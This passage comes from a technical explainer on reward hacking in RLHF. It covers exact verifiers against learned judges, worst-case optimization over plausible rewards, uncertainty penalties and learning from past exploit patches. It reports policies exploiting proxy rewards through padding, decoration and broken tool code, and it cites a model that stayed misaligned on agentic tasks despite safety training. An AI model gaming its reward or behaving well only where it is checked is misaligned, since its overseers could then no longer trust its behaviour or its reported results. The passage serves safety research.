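The second reference policy matters because a correction's effect depends on the policy it is used with. Lamparth and colleagues cite two observations that fit their theory. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. *RewardBench 2* reports that a high-scoring reward model can still perform poorly in PPO when it and the policy come from different lineages.

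These measurements need fairly large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 60% to 65%, a developer needs about 1,500 answers from each policy. Training runs also differ, so more answers from a single run are no substitute for more runs. Measuring many features makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent features and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lamparth and colleagues allow for noise by ignoring changes smaller than a set margin.

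Even a clean result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel," they write, and it may not hold on other kinds of prompt. They cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), in which a model behaved well after safety training on prompts like those used in that training but remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

### Checks that hold for every response

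For some properties, a developer can avoid learned judgements. A program can check that a response is valid code or has fewer than 300 words, and it applies the same rule to every response. A network's architecture can give a similar guarantee, as with the monotonic networks described earlier, but only for the quantities the network receives as input.

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a case where an exact check and a learned judge disagreed. They trained a small language model to write tools, each consisting of a Python function and a schema that lists the function's name and inputs for other models. A program gave zero reward if the function named in the schema did not exist in the code, while the scoring rule for a language-model judge only halved the score for the same fault.

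In an early version of the system, the share of tools that failed the structural check fell from 34.9% at step 1 to 2.6% at step 5, then jumped to 28.6% by step 7. The average reward was still rising at step 5 and did not indicate the coming increase in failures. The researchers think the judge had encouraged code with many helper functions, and the model took this style so far that the named function disappeared.

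They also argue that partial credit rewarded broken tools directly, since a broken tool that the judge scored 0.4 would still earn 0.2 at a weight of 0.5. This is doubtful because, by their own account, the system stopped broken attempts before the judge scored them. The jump also came just after the system replaced the model that tested the tools, although tools that passed the check did almost as well as before. The cause remains uncertain because there was only one run and no controlled repeat.

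Their conclusion, "Structural constraints belong in the verifier, not the judge," doesn't depend on that diagnosis. If a program can decide a question without error, using a learned judge instead only adds errors that the policy can exploit. They also recommend that an output that fails the exact check get no credit from the judge, so that style can't compensate for a structural fault.

Giving failures zero reward doesn't make them impossible. Suppose the reference policy fails a check 10% of the time, and passing earns one point more than failing. The optimal policy still fails 3.9% of the time at β = 1, and about five times in a million at β = 0.1. To eliminate failures, the developer also has to run the check on the finished system and discard any response that fails.

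Exact checks cover only what someone can define exactly. The instructions for Tam and colleagues' judge include an example of a tool whose schema and code agree on the function's name and inputs, but which solves only quadratic equations when the task includes fifth-degree equations. The tool passes every structural test even though it is useless for the task. Running it on sample questions catches this fault, but no finite set of questions can show that a tool is right for every input. Removing the judge from the final system lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%, which suggests that its softer judgement was also useful.

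In chat answers, too, a program can count words exactly but can't define which words are padding, because that depends on what the reader already knows and needs. It can't define tact or medical judgement either. A designer can replace "no padding" with "at most 300 words", but a policy can meet the new rule by cutting the caveats and keeping the padding.

### Preparing for the worst admissible reward

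When a property has no exact definition, the designer may still be able to rule out some reward functions. Let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons and satisfy every declared constraint. Instead of trusting one member of this set, the developer can optimize the policy for the worst of them:

maximize over π: [minimum over R in 𝓡 of E_π[R]] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

In the earlier example, where every chosen answer was one unit better and a hundred words longer, 𝓡 includes both a reward for quality alone and a reward for length alone. An answer padded with a hundred useless words has a worst-case gain of zero, because the true reward might be quality alone. But an answer that is one unit better and the same length also has a worst-case gain of zero, because the true reward might be length alone. Declaring that length must not matter leaves only the reward for quality, which raises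 the better answer's worst-case gain to one unit and keeps the padded answer's at zero.

Constraints shrink 𝓡, which makes this method less cautious. But if a constraint is false, the true reward may lie outside 𝓡, so the protection disappears.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve the problem for a set defined by one number. They admit every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. For single responses, scale the proxy p and the candidate reward R to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every admissible reward then has the form

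R = ρ · p + √(1 − ρ²) · z,

where z is an unknown part, uncorrelated with p. For a given policy, the most harmful z leaves an average reward of

ρ · E_π[p] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[p]²).

Here χ² is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference policy, another measure of how far the policy has moved. The second term penalizes movement that a higher proxy reward doesn't account for.

This penalty can be large for rare exploits that add little to a KL penalty. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, raising a response from one in a billion to 1% of the output gave a KL divergence of only about 0.15 but a √χ² of about 316.

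A policy chosen for its worst-case result improves true reward less when the proxy is actually sound. Among policies that shift a normally distributed proxy score upwards without changing its spread, the best worst-case result comes from a shift of about one standard deviation when ρ = 0.9, but only 0.3 when ρ = 0.4. In the second case, if the unknown part turns out to be harmless, the cautious policy gains 0.12 standard deviations of true reward, where a shift of one standard deviation would have gained 0.40.

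Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, including RLHF with a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter model standing in for the true reward. It had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalizes √χ², and its true reward remained competitive. In the RLHF setting, it also beat an ensemble of reward models on worst-case return. These worst-case results are unsurprising because the method optimizes for worst-case return. It also needs a value for ρ, which nobody knows in practice.

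A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed features, which is closer to what a designer would declare. It performed best under the worst-case reward built from those features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the list.

### Limiting the pressure

Each of these remedies leaves some errors in the reward, and the effect of those errors depends on how strongly the policy optimizes it. A KL penalty and early stopping both limit all changes to the policy, including useful ones, and early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, proposes stopping training according to a bound on the proxy's error, so the developer needs a trustworthy bound.

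An uncertainty penalty restrains the policy only where the reward is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the basic case, in which one of two actions has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Ordinary training favors that action even though its higher estimate may be an error.

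*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) compares several ways of using an ensemble of reward models, including taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. It argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. One can then let an adversary choose a worse distribution q at a cost of τ per unit of KL divergence from the original p:

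minimum over q of E_q[r] + τ · KL(q ‖ p) = −τ · log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus variance/(2τ), so subtracting a multiple of the variance is a softened form of worst-case optimization. With τ = 1, a response with mean reward 2.0 and variance 1 scores 1.5, while one with mean 1.8 and variance 0.04 scores 1.78 and ranks higher.

Other work applies the same caution to a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the worst case over all reward weights that are plausible given the comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a conservative estimate in best-of-n sampling and proves that the shortfall from the best choice shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

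These penalties depend on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. If every member of an ensemble overrates length by the same amount, their scores agree and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice. A declared constraint is useful here because it can correct an error even when all the models confidently make it.

### Learning from past patches

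Stuart Armstrong proposed in *Nearest Unblocked Strategy versus Learning Patches* (2017) that an AI should learn from the pattern of past patches for exploits instead of treating each patch as an isolated prohibition. For example, after corrections for length, bold text and flattering openings, a system might infer that decoration in general shouldn't earn reward, and discount emojis before anyone adds a rule about them. Methods that adapt or repair rubrics already do something similar with written criteria.

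The objection is that the learned pattern is another imperfect model, and a strong optimizer selects for whatever the pattern misses. Past patches also cover only the exploits that earlier policies found and developers noticed, and a more capable policy may find exploits that don't resemble them.

Suppose exploits make up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses and score 4 points too high, and the learned pattern blocks 99% of them. At β = 0.5, this cuts their share of the optimized policy's output from 23% to 0.3%. At β = 0.25, it cuts their share only from 99.9% to 90%, because the policy concentrates on the exploits that remain. Learning from patches can help a lot under moderate optimization pressure, but it can't make strong pressure safe unless the pattern misses almost no exploits.
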